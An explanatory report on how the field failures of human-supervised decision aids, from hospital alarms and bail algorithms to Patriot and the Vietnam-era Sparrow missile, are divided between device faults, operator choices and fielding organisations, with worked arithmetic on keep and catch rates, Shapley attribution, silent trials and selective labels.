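# Device faults and operator choices in the field failures of human-supervised decision aids

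## What human-supervised decision aids are and how they fail

A human-supervised decision aid is a device or program that detects, classifies or recommends, while a person decides whether to act. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system tracks aircraft by radar and labels each one friend, unknown or hostile, and a soldier decides whether to fire a missile at it. A hospital program marks regions of a head scan that look like bleeding, and a radiologist decides on the diagnosis and treatment.

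Human-supervised decision aids often do worse in the field than in tests. Some of the shortfall comes from the device and some from people, who are either operators or members of the fielding organisation. The operator is whoever uses the aid to make a decision, such as a soldier at a console or a radiologist at a screen. The fielding organisation is the army, hospital or agency that puts the aid into service and sets its modes, staffing, training and rules of use. (European law calls this body the "deployer", which lawyers sometimes gloss as "user", so it is easily confused with the operator.) The US Department of Homeland Security acts as a fielding organisation when it forbids its staff to rely solely on AI outputs for an arrest, a search or a denial of benefits. Its chief AI officer may now waive that rule, as MeriTalk reported in *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

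The operator's part is the launch choice, the decision to act on the aid now. The term fits missiles best, but it also covers decisions to treat a patient, detain a suspect or approve a claim.

### Approving each action, or only watching

In the two main forms of supervision, a person either approves each action before it happens (a human "in the loop") or watches the system act by itself and can stop it (a human "on the loop"). The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses other names. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but the operator can intervene to stop the engagement.

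Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the two vocabularies match only roughly. Under the Pentagon's wording, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if the operator picks the target and software picks the moment to fire, so an operator can choose the target without fully controlling the launch. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS.

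The two forms differ most in what happens when the operator does nothing. A system that needs approval for each shot does not fire, so a real missile may get through, while a system that the operator only monitors shoots at whatever it has classified as hostile, which may be an airliner.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the modes of Patriot with those of Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based counterpart. Both have a mode in which the computer identifies threats and a person fires, and another in which the computer fires at anything that meets set parameters and a person can halt it. The organisation that fields the system largely decides which mode a crew uses. The drone maker Anduril marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each strike, according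 to Just Security.

Civilian rules can be stricter than military ones. For certain systems that identify people, the European Union's AI Act bars any action on an identification until two people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* emphasizes that the confirmations must be separate, so it is not enough for a second person to countersign the first person's verdict.

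Formal approval can mean very little, though, because someone with ten seconds to decide and no information except the aid's own label is hardly in a position to refuse. American medical regulation depends partly on whether users can judge a recommendation for themselves. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device only if, among other conditions, it is meant to let clinicians independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. Software for time-critical decisions stays under device regulation, as JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains.

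Either form of supervision can include a gate, an automatic check that allows an action, blocks it or sends it to a person, according to set conditions. Similarly, the Department of Defense requires a weapon to break off an engagement, or get further input from its operator before continuing, if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended.

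### Where a failure can start

The makers of a device design it for certain conditions, such as a range and angle of fire for a missile or a type of patient for a diagnostic program. That set of conditions is its envelope. Device reliability is how often the device does what its makers built it to do when people use it inside the envelope. A failure can start in four places:

1. The device works badly inside its envelope.
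2. Someone uses the device outside its envelope.
3. The operator handles its advice wrongly.
4. The fielding organisation chose the wrong mode, training or setting.

Kahn and colleagues sort the causes of over-reliance into user, technical design and organisation, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, group the conditions for good oversight in much the same way. This report adds a distinction between devices that fail inside their envelope and those that fail outside it, because the remedies differ. An engineer is needed to fix a missile that fails at a range its makers promised, but may not be able to help if a pilot fires the same missile from too close.

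The edge of the envelope is often in dispute. A Department of Defense directive lists malfunctions, coding errors, human error, faulty interaction between human and machine, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure. A weapon that fails under foreseeable jamming has failed inside the envelope, even if jamming at first seems to lie outside it, because the directive also calls for weapons that work against enemies who take realistic countermeasures. The list has no entry for a bad choice by the fielding organisation, although it is open-ended and other parts of the directive require training and doctrine.

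Operators make three kinds of error. They can act on wrong advice (a commission error), fail to act because the aid gave no warning (an omission error), or reject correct advice (a wrong override). Many commission and omission errors stem from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the car hit the trailer while the driver was watching a film. Kahn and colleagues use driving to illustrate omission errors, but this driver had also ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel, so the crash does not fit neatly under one label.

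An operator's keep rate is the share of correct advice that the operator follows, and the catch rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator corrects. Both rates are needed to judge an operator's record, because an operator who follows the aid every time has a keep rate of 100 per cent and a catch rate of zero.

Some operator errors also originate with designers and managers. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They used "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on human performance, and argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Patriot may be an example. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics faulted the training for drilling crews by rote, so a soldier who trusted the system too readily was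 partly doing what the Army had taught.

### An invented alarm and forty missed patients

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a serious infection. An alarm program flags 80 of them, and staff act on 60 of those alarms. Forty patients miss timely treatment, 20 because the program didn't flag them and 20 because staff didn't act on a correct alarm. The share of correct alarms that staff act on, called the keep rate, is 75 per cent. Multiplying it by the share of patients flagged gives the share treated in time (0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60). On this count, the program and the staff are equally at fault.

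False alarms may explain why the staff ignored 20 correct ones. Suppose the hospital also had 900 patients without an infection, and the alarm sounded for 320 of them. Staff then heard 400 alarms, of which 80 were correct. A nurse who has walked to four uninfected patients for every infected one has some reason to finish another task first. Now suppose the makers improve the program so that false alarms fall from 320 to 40, and the same nurses, with no new training, act on 76 of the 80 correct alarms instead of 60. In that case, 16 of the 20 wrong overrides were a response to false alarms. The first count attributed them to staff because a person was the last to handle the case.

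The program may give false alarms because it is poor at telling sick patients from healthy ones, which is a device fault. Or the hospital may have set the alarm threshold low to miss fewer infections, and accepted more false alarms as a result. In that case the failure began with the hospital's choice of setting, and both the nurses and the makers have a defence.

Responsibility for the alarm's own 20 misses can be reassigned in the same way. Suppose 15 of the missed patients were transplant patients taking drugs that suppress fever, and the makers had designed the alarm for general wards. The alarm then flagged 80 of the 85 patients within its envelope, giving a device reliability of 94 per cent rather than the crude 80 per cent. Whoever switched the alarm on in the transplant ward is responsible for the other 15 misses. The staff may share that responsibility. If some of those patients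 looked plainly ill, a nurse who stayed away because no alarm had sounded made an omission error.

Leaving that last complication aside, five of the 20 device misses occurred inside the device's envelope and 15 outside it. False alarms provoked 16 of the 20 overrides, and the other four are still attributed to the staff. Real investigators seldom get figures this clear, because they cannot rerun the year with a better alarm.

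The figures also depend on the benchmark, which is the standard of device or operator used to measure the shortfall. The benchmark for the count above is a perfect alarm and perfect staff. If the alarm had found only 90 of 100 infections in trials, its shortfall against that benchmark would be 10. If the hospital's doctors had treated 65 of 100 in time before it had an alarm, the present 60 would suggest that the aid had made matters worse.

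### Repair, retrain, restrict or withdraw

Failures with different origins need different remedies. In the invented hospital, the makers can try to repair whatever caused the five misses. The hospital can restrict the alarm to general wards, though it will then need another way to monitor the transplant patients. A better program or a higher threshold would deal with most of the ignored alarms, but a higher threshold would probably miss some infections that the alarm now catches. Retraining suits the last four cases. A manager who saw only the first count might send every nurse on a course, which might work but would also lead to 320 needless visits to healthy patients. If doctors really did better without the alarm, the hospital should withdraw it.

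Operators cannot apply most of these remedies themselves. In Gaube and colleagues' head-scan example, a radiologist can override a single output. Limiting the program to certain patient groups requires a governance committee, and suspending it for the affected conditions and reporting the problem to the vendor require a clinical lead.

The best remedy for a failure may also lie somewhere other than its origin. American road-safety regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was reportedly in use and foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. They also found that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla responded in December 2023 by recalling two million cars for a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks. As Kahn and colleagues note, the update came without any training, and the regulators opened a new investigation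 the following April.

The division also affects who is held responsible for the harm. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. The nurse with 400 alarms to answer is close to that position. European law puts much of the burden on the companies that supply high-risk systems. *Article 14* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to enable a system's overseers to understand its limits and remain aware of automation bias. The legal study *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that this focus on suppliers does too little to address design and context as causes of the bias. The objection seems fair, since a warning about over-reliance does not give overseers more time to check. The law firm Orrick reports in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that these duties will apply to many systems only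 from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned.

Nobody can separate device faults from operator choices in a failure record without data from after the aid entered service. In 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, whose tasks included identifying targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

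## How a failure record is divided between device and operator

When an action succeeds only if the device works and the operator acts correctly, its success rate is the product of the rates at each stage. The invented hospital's treatment rate of 60 per cent was such a product. Each added stage that sometimes fails lowers the rate further. A missile shot might have four stages: the pilot fires inside the envelope, the motor lights, the seeker tracks the target and the warhead explodes. If each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, only 66 per cent of shots succeed, although no single stage has a bad record.

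Multiplying gives the right total as long as investigators measure each rate among the cases that reached that stage. Dividing the failures is harder, because charging each one to the first stage that failed understates the part played by later stages. The hospital's first count charged 20 lost patients to the program and 20 to the staff. But the staff never had the chance to ignore an alarm for the 20 patients the program missed. If they had ignored a quarter of those alarms, as they did with the others, five of the 20 would have gone untreated even with a perfect program. So the program alone accounted for 15 of the lost patients and the staff alone for 20, while saving the last five would have required both to improve.

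### When the operator can correct the aid

A chain has no place for an operator who rescues a case that the device got wrong. Where the device gives advice, the calculation needs three rates: the aid's accuracy (a), the operator's keep rate (k) and the operator's catch rate (c). Field accuracy, F, is then

F = a·k + (1 − a)·c

The term a·k covers correct advice that the operator followed, and (1 − a)·c covers wrong advice that the operator corrected. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) uses the same sum with different symbols for yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting wrong advice always produces the right answer. With more than two options, an operator can reject a wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one, so c should count only the cases that end in the right diagnosis.

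Suppose an aid is right in 900 of 1,000 cases (a = 0.9), and its operator follows 95 per cent of the correct advice (k = 0.95) and corrects 30 per cent of the wrong advice (c = 0.3). The operator gets 855 + 30 = 885 cases right, so F is 0.885. That is 15 fewer than the aid alone would have got right, because the operator corrected 30 of its errors but rejected its correct advice in 45 cases. In general, an operator improves on the aid alone only if (1 − a)·c exceeds a·(1 − k).

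That condition gets harder to meet as aids improve. With this aid and this keep rate, the catch rate would have to exceed 45 per cent. If the aid were right 99 per cent of the time, the same operator would spoil about 50 cases in 1,000 and have only 10 to rescue, so even a perfect catch rate would not be enough. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants who saw a predicted outcome alongside the advice followed 83.8 per cent of correct recommendations and overrode 29.1 per cent of incorrect ones. People with those rates improve on an aid only if it is right less than about 64 per cent of the time.

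The formula weights all errors equally, but an army or a court may consider some errors worse than others. An operator who spoils 45 cases and rescues 30 is still worth having if a rescue matters more than one and a half times as much as a spoiled case. That is probably true for a crew deciding whether to fire on what may be an airliner. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) use this kind of weighting to measure judges' decisions, so that demanding bail needlessly can count for less than releasing someone who then commits a crime.

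### Averaging over the order of repair

The operator in the example fails in 115 of 1,000 cases (11.5%). In 45 of these, the operator wrongly overrode the device, and only a better operator could have prevented those failures. The other 70 are device errors that the operator did not catch. Either a better device or a better operator would have prevented them, so they are attributed to both.

One way to divide the failures between device and operator is to imagine perfecting each in turn and see how much accuracy rises, but the answer depends on the order. Perfecting the device first raises accuracy from 88.5 to 95 per cent, a gain of 6.5 points, and perfecting the operator then adds the last 5. If the operator is perfected first, he or she catches every error the aid makes, so accuracy rises to 100 per cent and perfecting the device adds nothing. The operator's share is therefore 5 points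 in the first order and 11.5 in the second.

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is the average of each party's contribution over every possible order. Its original use was to share out fairly a profit that several producers had earned together, as *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains, and researchers have since adapted it to responsibility. In the example:

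- Operator: (5 + 11.5) ÷ 2 = 8.25 points
- Device: (6.5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 3.25 points

The operator bears about 72 per cent of the shortfall. Sorting the failures by hand assigns the operator 8 points, made up of all 4.5 points of wrong overrides and half of the 7 shared points. This is a quarter-point below the 72 per cent share because it leaves out the extra correct advice that a perfect device would give and this operator would reject.

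The same method splits the hospital's five shared patients equally. This attributes 17.5 lost patients to the program and 22.5 to the staff, so the staff's share is 56 per cent rather than half, as in the first count. The method can also include the fielding organisation as a third party, but it then has to average six orders instead of two and requires an estimate of what accuracy would be after each combination of repairs.

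Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley methods tend to put too much blame on whoever contributes more to an outcome. Their alternative also considers what each party could be expected to know. This is a good objection if the aim is to assign blame, because an operator who had no real chance to check the advice may contribute a great deal to a failure and deserve very little blame. The Shapley figure is better suited to the narrower task of estimating how much accuracy each repair would recover.

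### Measured against what?

The 72 per cent figure is based on the standard of a perfect operator who corrects every error. Such an operator would in effect have to know the right answer without the aid, and so would not need it.

Suppose instead that the best attainable operator has a keep rate of 0.98 and a catch rate of 0.50, while the device is still compared with a perfect one. Repairing the device first raises accuracy by 6.5 points to 95 per cent, and the better operator then adds 3 points to reach 98. Improving the operator first raises accuracy by 4.7 points to 93.2 per cent, and repairing the device then adds 4.8. Averaged over the two orders, the operator accounts for 3.85 points and the device for 5.65, so the operator's share is about 41 per cent. Only 9.5 of the 11.5 points are now removable, because even the best operator rejects 2 per cent of a perfect device's advice.

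A perfect device is as unrealistic as a perfect operator. If engineers can achieve an accuracy of at most 0.95, the operator's share goes back up to 60 per cent.

| Benchmark device | Benchmark operator | Removable points | Device's part | Operator's part | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | k = 1, c = 1 | 11.5 | 3.25 | 8.25 | 72% |
| a = 1 | k = 0.98, c = 0.50 | 9.5 | 5.65 | 3.85 | 41% |
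| a = 0.95 | k = 0.98, c = 0.50 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 60% |

All three rows describe the same 115 failures. A manufacturer's lawyer would choose the top row and an operator's lawyer the middle one. Both would be citing accurate figures, so a share can't be interpreted without knowing its benchmark.

The table's figures also depend on operators behaving the same way after engineers repair the device, which is doubtful. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people soon relied too much on automation that performed well and too little on automation that performed badly. If greater trust in a perfect device raised the keep rate from 0.95 to 0.99, repairing the device first would recover 10.5 points instead of 6.5. The operator's share in the top row would then fall from 72 to 54 per cent.

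*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to estimate how well the best attainable operator would perform. This ideal operator knows the details of the case, a person's own first judgement and the aid's advice, and chooses whichever of the two judgements is more likely to be right. The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the aid or always following the person. The difference in performance between the baseline and the ideal operator is the most that combining the person and the aid could add.

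Guo and colleagues then distinguish operator loss caused by following the aid too often or too seldom overall from loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. The operator in the worked example rejects 75 of 1,000 pieces of advice, when 100 are wrong. If all 75 rejections had fallen on wrong advice, accuracy would have been 97.5 per cent. Telling this operator to be more sceptical would do little good, because rejecting too little accounts for 2.5 points of the 11.5-point shortfall from perfect accuracy, while choosing the wrong pieces to reject accounts for 9.

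Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and found that most of the loss in performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely too much on the AI. People did over-rely, but this accounted for little of the loss. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal operator barely improved on it, so it would have been unfair to expect anyone to catch a high share of its errors. The ideal operator is only an estimate, and when every case is different, one fitted to past data looks better than any real operator could be. Guo and colleagues therefore also checked their conclusions with a more cautious version that groups similar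 cases.

Comparing an aid with the average operator can also mislead. Suppose a cautious doctor flags 95 per cent of risky pregnancies and 45 per cent of safe ones, while a less cautious colleague flags 50 per cent of the risky and 5 per cent of the safe. An algorithm could match either doctor exactly by moving its threshold. On average, the doctors flag 72.5 per cent of risky pregnancies and 25 per cent of safe ones, but at a threshold that also flags 25 per cent of safe pregnancies, the algorithm might flag 82 per cent of risky ones. The average makes the doctors look worse than the algorithm, although each is as good at telling the cases apart. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem and therefore compares doctors with the algorithm one at a time. The problem was a concern in the paper's Chinese pregnancy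 data, where some doctors called almost every patient high-risk and others almost none.

### Getting a, k and c from data

Logs of every piece of advice, action and true answer are enough to calculate all three rates, but not to determine whether the advice influenced anyone, because an operator who agrees with an aid may have reached the same conclusion alone. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues showed a judge an algorithm's bail recommendations in randomly chosen cases and withheld them in the others. The judge's decisions matched 75.5 per cent of the recommendations shown and 69.9 per cent of those withheld.

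Asking operators for a judgement before they see the advice helps to distinguish following the advice from already agreeing with it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, 20 of which used this two-step procedure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first judgement already matches the advice.

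Suppose the operator in the worked example had recorded first judgements:

| | Cases | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 900 | 720 | 855 |
| Aid wrong | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 780 | 885 |

If the operator never abandoned a judgement that the aid confirmed, the operator accepted correct advice in 135 of the 180 cases where it contradicted his or her own judgement. That is 75 per cent, compared with the overall keep rate of 95 per cent. In 30 of the 70 uncaught errors, the operator had the right answer and gave it up. In the other 40, neither the operator nor the aid had it at any stage. Training in when to hold firm might prevent some of the 30, but preventing the other 40 would require better information or a better device.

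The operator was 78 per cent accurate alone and 88.5 per cent accurate with the aid, but the aid alone was 90 per cent accurate. People can agree on all these figures and still argue about whether the aid or the operator was at fault. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, separate how well the aid predicts from whether it does better than an unaided person and from what happens when a person receives its advice, and an answer to one of these questions does not settle the others.

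Two-step experiments have their own weaknesses. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may stick to their first guess, and that many real jobs never require one. The participants are also rarely the people who would use the aid at work. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, whose keep and catch rates may not generalize to experienced radiologists.

Researchers can measure an aid's accuracy without operator influence by running it on live cases and hiding its output from everyone who makes decisions. Medical researchers call this a silent trial. In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues tested a program that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The program had scored 0.90 in development, on a scale where 1 means patients are ranked perfectly and 0.5 is chance. In the silent trial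 it scored 0.50 and flagged every kidney as obstructed.

The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side made almost no difference. The main cause was the image format. The developers had trained the program on JPEGs, and the new images were PNGs. Saving them as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85, and a retrained version scored about 0.91 on a further set of patients. None of this failure could be the clinicians' fault, because they never saw the predictions. If the hospital had simply switched the program on, the clinicians would have faced an alarm for every child, and investigators might later have spent a long time asking why they had obeyed or ignored it.

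A silent trial cannot measure keep or catch rates, and it still needs a correct answer to compare with each output. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually needed surgery, so clinicians' decisions helped to define the correct answer. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true at the trial site.

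The Dane County trial measured what advice adds to an operator's decisions by randomizing whether a judge saw it. When a judge demands cash bail, nobody learns how the arrestee would have behaved if released without it. The number of needless bail demands is therefore unknown, but randomization lets researchers calculate how much the advice changes that number.

Suppose 1,000 arrestees come before the judge with a recommendation and 1,000 without. Chance makes the two groups alike, so about the same number in each, N, would behave well if released. If the judge releases 620 of these people in one group and 600 in the other, the needless bail demands are N − 620 and N − 600. The difference is 20, whatever N is. Crimes by people whom the judge did release are visible in both groups, so the comparison is complete. (In the actual trial, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's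 decisions.)

This works only if arrestees don't know whether the judge saw a recommendation, and if seeing recommendations in some cases doesn't change how the judge decides the rest. It also leaves uncertain how accurate the algorithm would be on its own. In 89 of the 943 cases without a displayed recommendation, the algorithm would have released the person on a signature but the judge demanded cash. Depending on how those 89 people would have behaved if released on a signature, the comparison between algorithm and judge could move by up to 9.4 percentage points in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by using data from the other group, but they cannot reduce it to one number without further assumptions.

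An experiment can avoid most of this uncertainty by giving some cases to the aid alone, some to a person alone and some to both, provided that the researchers know the true answers. The aid-only arm gives *a*, the person-only arm gives a baseline without advice, and logs from the joint arm give *k* and *c*. Few courts or hospitals would let an aid decide real cases alone for a study, so researchers mostly make this comparison in laboratories or on old cases with known answers.

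When an experiment isn't possible, ordinary logs can at least show whether operators have information that the aid lacks. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) compared emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who had identical risk scores. At most score levels, physicians' admission decisions still helped predict which patients would suffer harm. Operators without such information have little basis for catching the aid's errors, though having it doesn't guarantee that they will catch many of them.

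### Cases that never reach the record

The gap in the bail data is an example of selective labels, where the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the problem pervasive well beyond criminal justice. In the military case, a crew that holds fire on a radar contact may never find out what the contact was.

A failure record can be badly skewed if it includes outcomes only for the alarms an operator acts on. Suppose an aid raises 200 alarms and the operator acts on the 100 that look most convincing, of which 90 prove real. According to the record, the aid is right 90 per cent of the time. If 50 of the dismissed alarms were also real, the aid was right about 140 of the 200, or 70 per cent, and the operator wrongly overrode 50 alarms that are missing from the record. In this case the record makes both the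 aid and the operator look better than they were. It measures how often alarms are real among those the operator found convincing, not among all alarms, a distinction that *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) sets out formally.

An operator's action can also change the outcome, as *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) emphasizes. If staff treat a flagged patient early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, a correct alarm may be recorded as false. Statistical adjustment helps only partly, because operators often act on things that the record lacks, such as a patient's colour or a defendant's manner. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this situation and obtains only a range of possible answers, unless it assumes that the recorded facts explain which outcomes are missing.

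Investigators can distort the record further by entering "human error" as the cause by default. All 115 failures in the worked example ended with the operator either rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice. Investigators using a form with one box for the final cause could therefore attribute all of them to the operator. If they blamed the operator only when the aid had been right, they would attribute 45 of the 115 failures, or 39 per cent, to the operator.

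The person who acts last may have had little influence on the result. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, warn that putting a human into the loop does not ensure that the person contributes meaningfully to the outcome. For a single past event, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) proposes measuring how much the person added to the information behind the decision and, separately, how reasonable the action was. Both measures require investigators to know what the aid displayed, how reliable it was, and what else the operator could see, details that an accident form with a single box for the cause cannot record.

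Accident forms also cover only accidents that happened. The operator in the example correctly overrode the aid in 30 of 1,000 cases, and each of those cases ended well. An investigator who reads only the 115 failure reports will therefore find all 45 of the operator's wrong overrides and none of the 30 correct ones.

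## Air-to-air missiles over Vietnam

Between June 1965 and September 1968, US Navy and Air Force pilots fired almost 600 air-to-air missiles at North Vietnamese aircraft and made about one kill for every ten attempts to fire. In July 1968 the head of the Navy ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out why the kill rate was so low. Ault's team followed the missiles from the factory to the aircraft carrier, the cockpit and the repair shop. Its findings appeared in Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), better known as the Ault Report. One table divides the Sparrow missile's failures among the stages of a shot, which provides a real case for testing the arithmetic for dividing a failure record.

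The F-4 Phantom, the main American fighter of the war, carried two kinds of missile and at first had no gun. The Sidewinder homes on heat and depends little on the aircraft that fires it. The Sparrow follows radar waves that the launching aircraft bounces off the target, so the aircraft's radar and fire-control computer must keep working until the missile arrives.

*Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) reports that the services' operational tests predicted hit rates of 71 per cent for the Sparrow and 65 per cent for the Sidewinder. In the bombing campaign of 1965 to 1968, crews fired about 330 Sparrows for about 27 kills, or 8 per cent. The testers had nearly always used drones that flew high and did not manoeuvre, and had artificially strengthened the radar reflections of many of them. When a missile failed, they blamed poor maintenance or a badly run test instead of a design flaw. The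 71 per cent figure was therefore a poor benchmark for judging either the missile or the pilots.

### Where the Sparrow shots failed

The Ault Report gives success rates for newly made Sparrows, for Sparrows in service with the fleet and fired in the United States, and for Sparrows fired in combat. The figures for new missiles came from the Navy's missile test centre. The combat figures came mostly from the Red Baron studies, a Pentagon project to reconstruct every air battle of the war.

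| Stage | New production | Fleet tests | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system and missile | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Motor fires | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Aircrew | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuzing | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Total | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Each total is the product of the rates above it. The first row combines the rates for the aircraft's radar and computer (the control system) and the missile's guidance. In fleet tests these were 0.57 and 0.65, which multiply to 0.37. In combat nobody could tell control system failures from guidance failures, partly because the Navy made little use of telemetry, the radio signals that carry data on a missile's condition in flight.

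The combat column depends heavily on what crews remembered. *Air-to-Air Encounters in Southeast Asia* (1967), by the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group (WSEG), was the first of four planned Red Baron volumes. Interviews produced so much more material than WSEG had expected from the official reports that it had to borrow four Navy pilots for two weeks and nine Air Force pilots for thirty days to help sort it. Pilots can describe where they were when they fired, but they are less able to explain why a missile missed.

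The table's 13 per cent is also higher than the 8 per cent that Angevine's counts imply. The two figures may cover different firings. The table has no row for a missile that explodes as intended but does not bring down the enemy aircraft.

Attributing each failed shot to the first stage that failed would again understate the contribution of later stages. Logarithms avoid this problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. A stage's share of the gap between the combat success rate and a perfect one is the logarithm of the stage's rate divided by the logarithm of the overall rate. For the aircrew, that is ln 0.68 ÷ ln 0.128, or 19 per cent. For a drop between two settings, the same calculation replaces each rate with the ratio of the combat rate to the earlier rate.

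| Stage | Gap between combat and perfection | Drop from new production | Drop from fleet tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system and missile | 53% | 51% | 15% |
| Motor fires | 14% | 18% | 26% |
| Aircrew | 19% | 25% | 61% |
| Fuzing | 15% | 6% | −2% |

The first column adds up to 101 because of rounding. The last figure is negative because fuses did very slightly better in combat than in fleet tests. The Shapley average gives similar results. With all the equipment counted as one party, it puts the aircrew's share at 22, 27 and 61 per cent.

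The 61 per cent applies to a fairly small drop, from 0.23 to 0.13. On the logarithmic scale, 62 per cent of the Sparrow's decline from factory to combat had already occurred on test ranges in the United States, and aircrew caused only 3 per cent of that earlier decline.

The shares do not measure what a repair would achieve on its own. A perfect aircrew with the same equipment would have raised the success rate from 0.13 to about 0.19, or six more successes in every 100 attempts. A perfect control system and missile with the same aircrew would have raised it to 0.38. With that better equipment, perfecting the aircrew would have added another 18 percentage points instead of six. A service that looked only at immediate gains would therefore have undervalued training for as long as its missiles were bad.

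### Equipment faults that began with the Navy

The rows for equipment reflect maintenance as well as manufacturing. The control system's success rate fell from 0.87 in new production to 0.57 in the fleet, and the Ault Report links much of this drop to maintenance. Until July 1968 the Navy had no programme for overhauling the control system in the F-4B version of the Phantom. A newer system in the F-4J ran for only five to ten hours between failures. Its self-test was supposed to locate faults, but at the fighter base at Miramar in California it prompted only a fifth of maintenance work and traced the fault to a removable part only 18 per cent of the time.

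Ault's team wanted commanders to stop treating an F-4 as fully ready for duty if its missile control system was not. It repeatedly found squadrons going to sea with aircraft that had never fired a missile. Carrier crews who handled missiles alongside ordinary bombs were often undertrained, and the team remarked that "missiles treated like bombs frequently perform like bombs." In this report's terms, these are failures of the fielding organisation, although the table lists them as device failures.

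The failures of the Sparrow's motor seem more clearly a design fault. The motor failed to fire in 25 per cent of combat shots, and the pilot could do nothing about it except fire another missile. Ault's team blamed most of these failures on the complexity of the launch arrangement. Engineers had originally designed the missile to leave the aircraft along a rail, then adapted it for a launcher that pushed it clear of the aircraft before the motor fired.

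Some failures are harder to classify as device faults or operator choices. When two F-4s in the same formation used radar frequencies that were too close together, one aircraft's signals could misguide the other's missile or set off its fuze early. An investigator who had only the evidence from the failed shot would probably record a guidance or fuzing failure, but a different formation or choice of frequencies would have prevented it.

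### What the aircrew figure includes

The aircrew row covers "procedural or tactical errors, out of envelope, etc.", according to the Ault Report. Although the pilot chooses when to fire, it was unreasonable to expect an average crew over Hanoi to stay inside the envelope. When experienced fighter pilots from VX-4, a Navy test squadron, practised on a range that tracked every aircraft, about half of their simulated missile shots were also outside the envelope. These pilots were probably close to the best the Navy had, and nobody was shooting at them.

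The fire-control computer, which calculated the missile's launch zone, was part of the problem. Its designers had built it for attacks on large bombers flying high and straight, but the targets over Vietnam were small fighters that turned hard at low altitude. Pilots therefore judged the launch zone by what Ault's team called "eyeball and intuition". The displays that might have helped sat low in the cockpit, where a pilot could read them only by looking away from the enemy.

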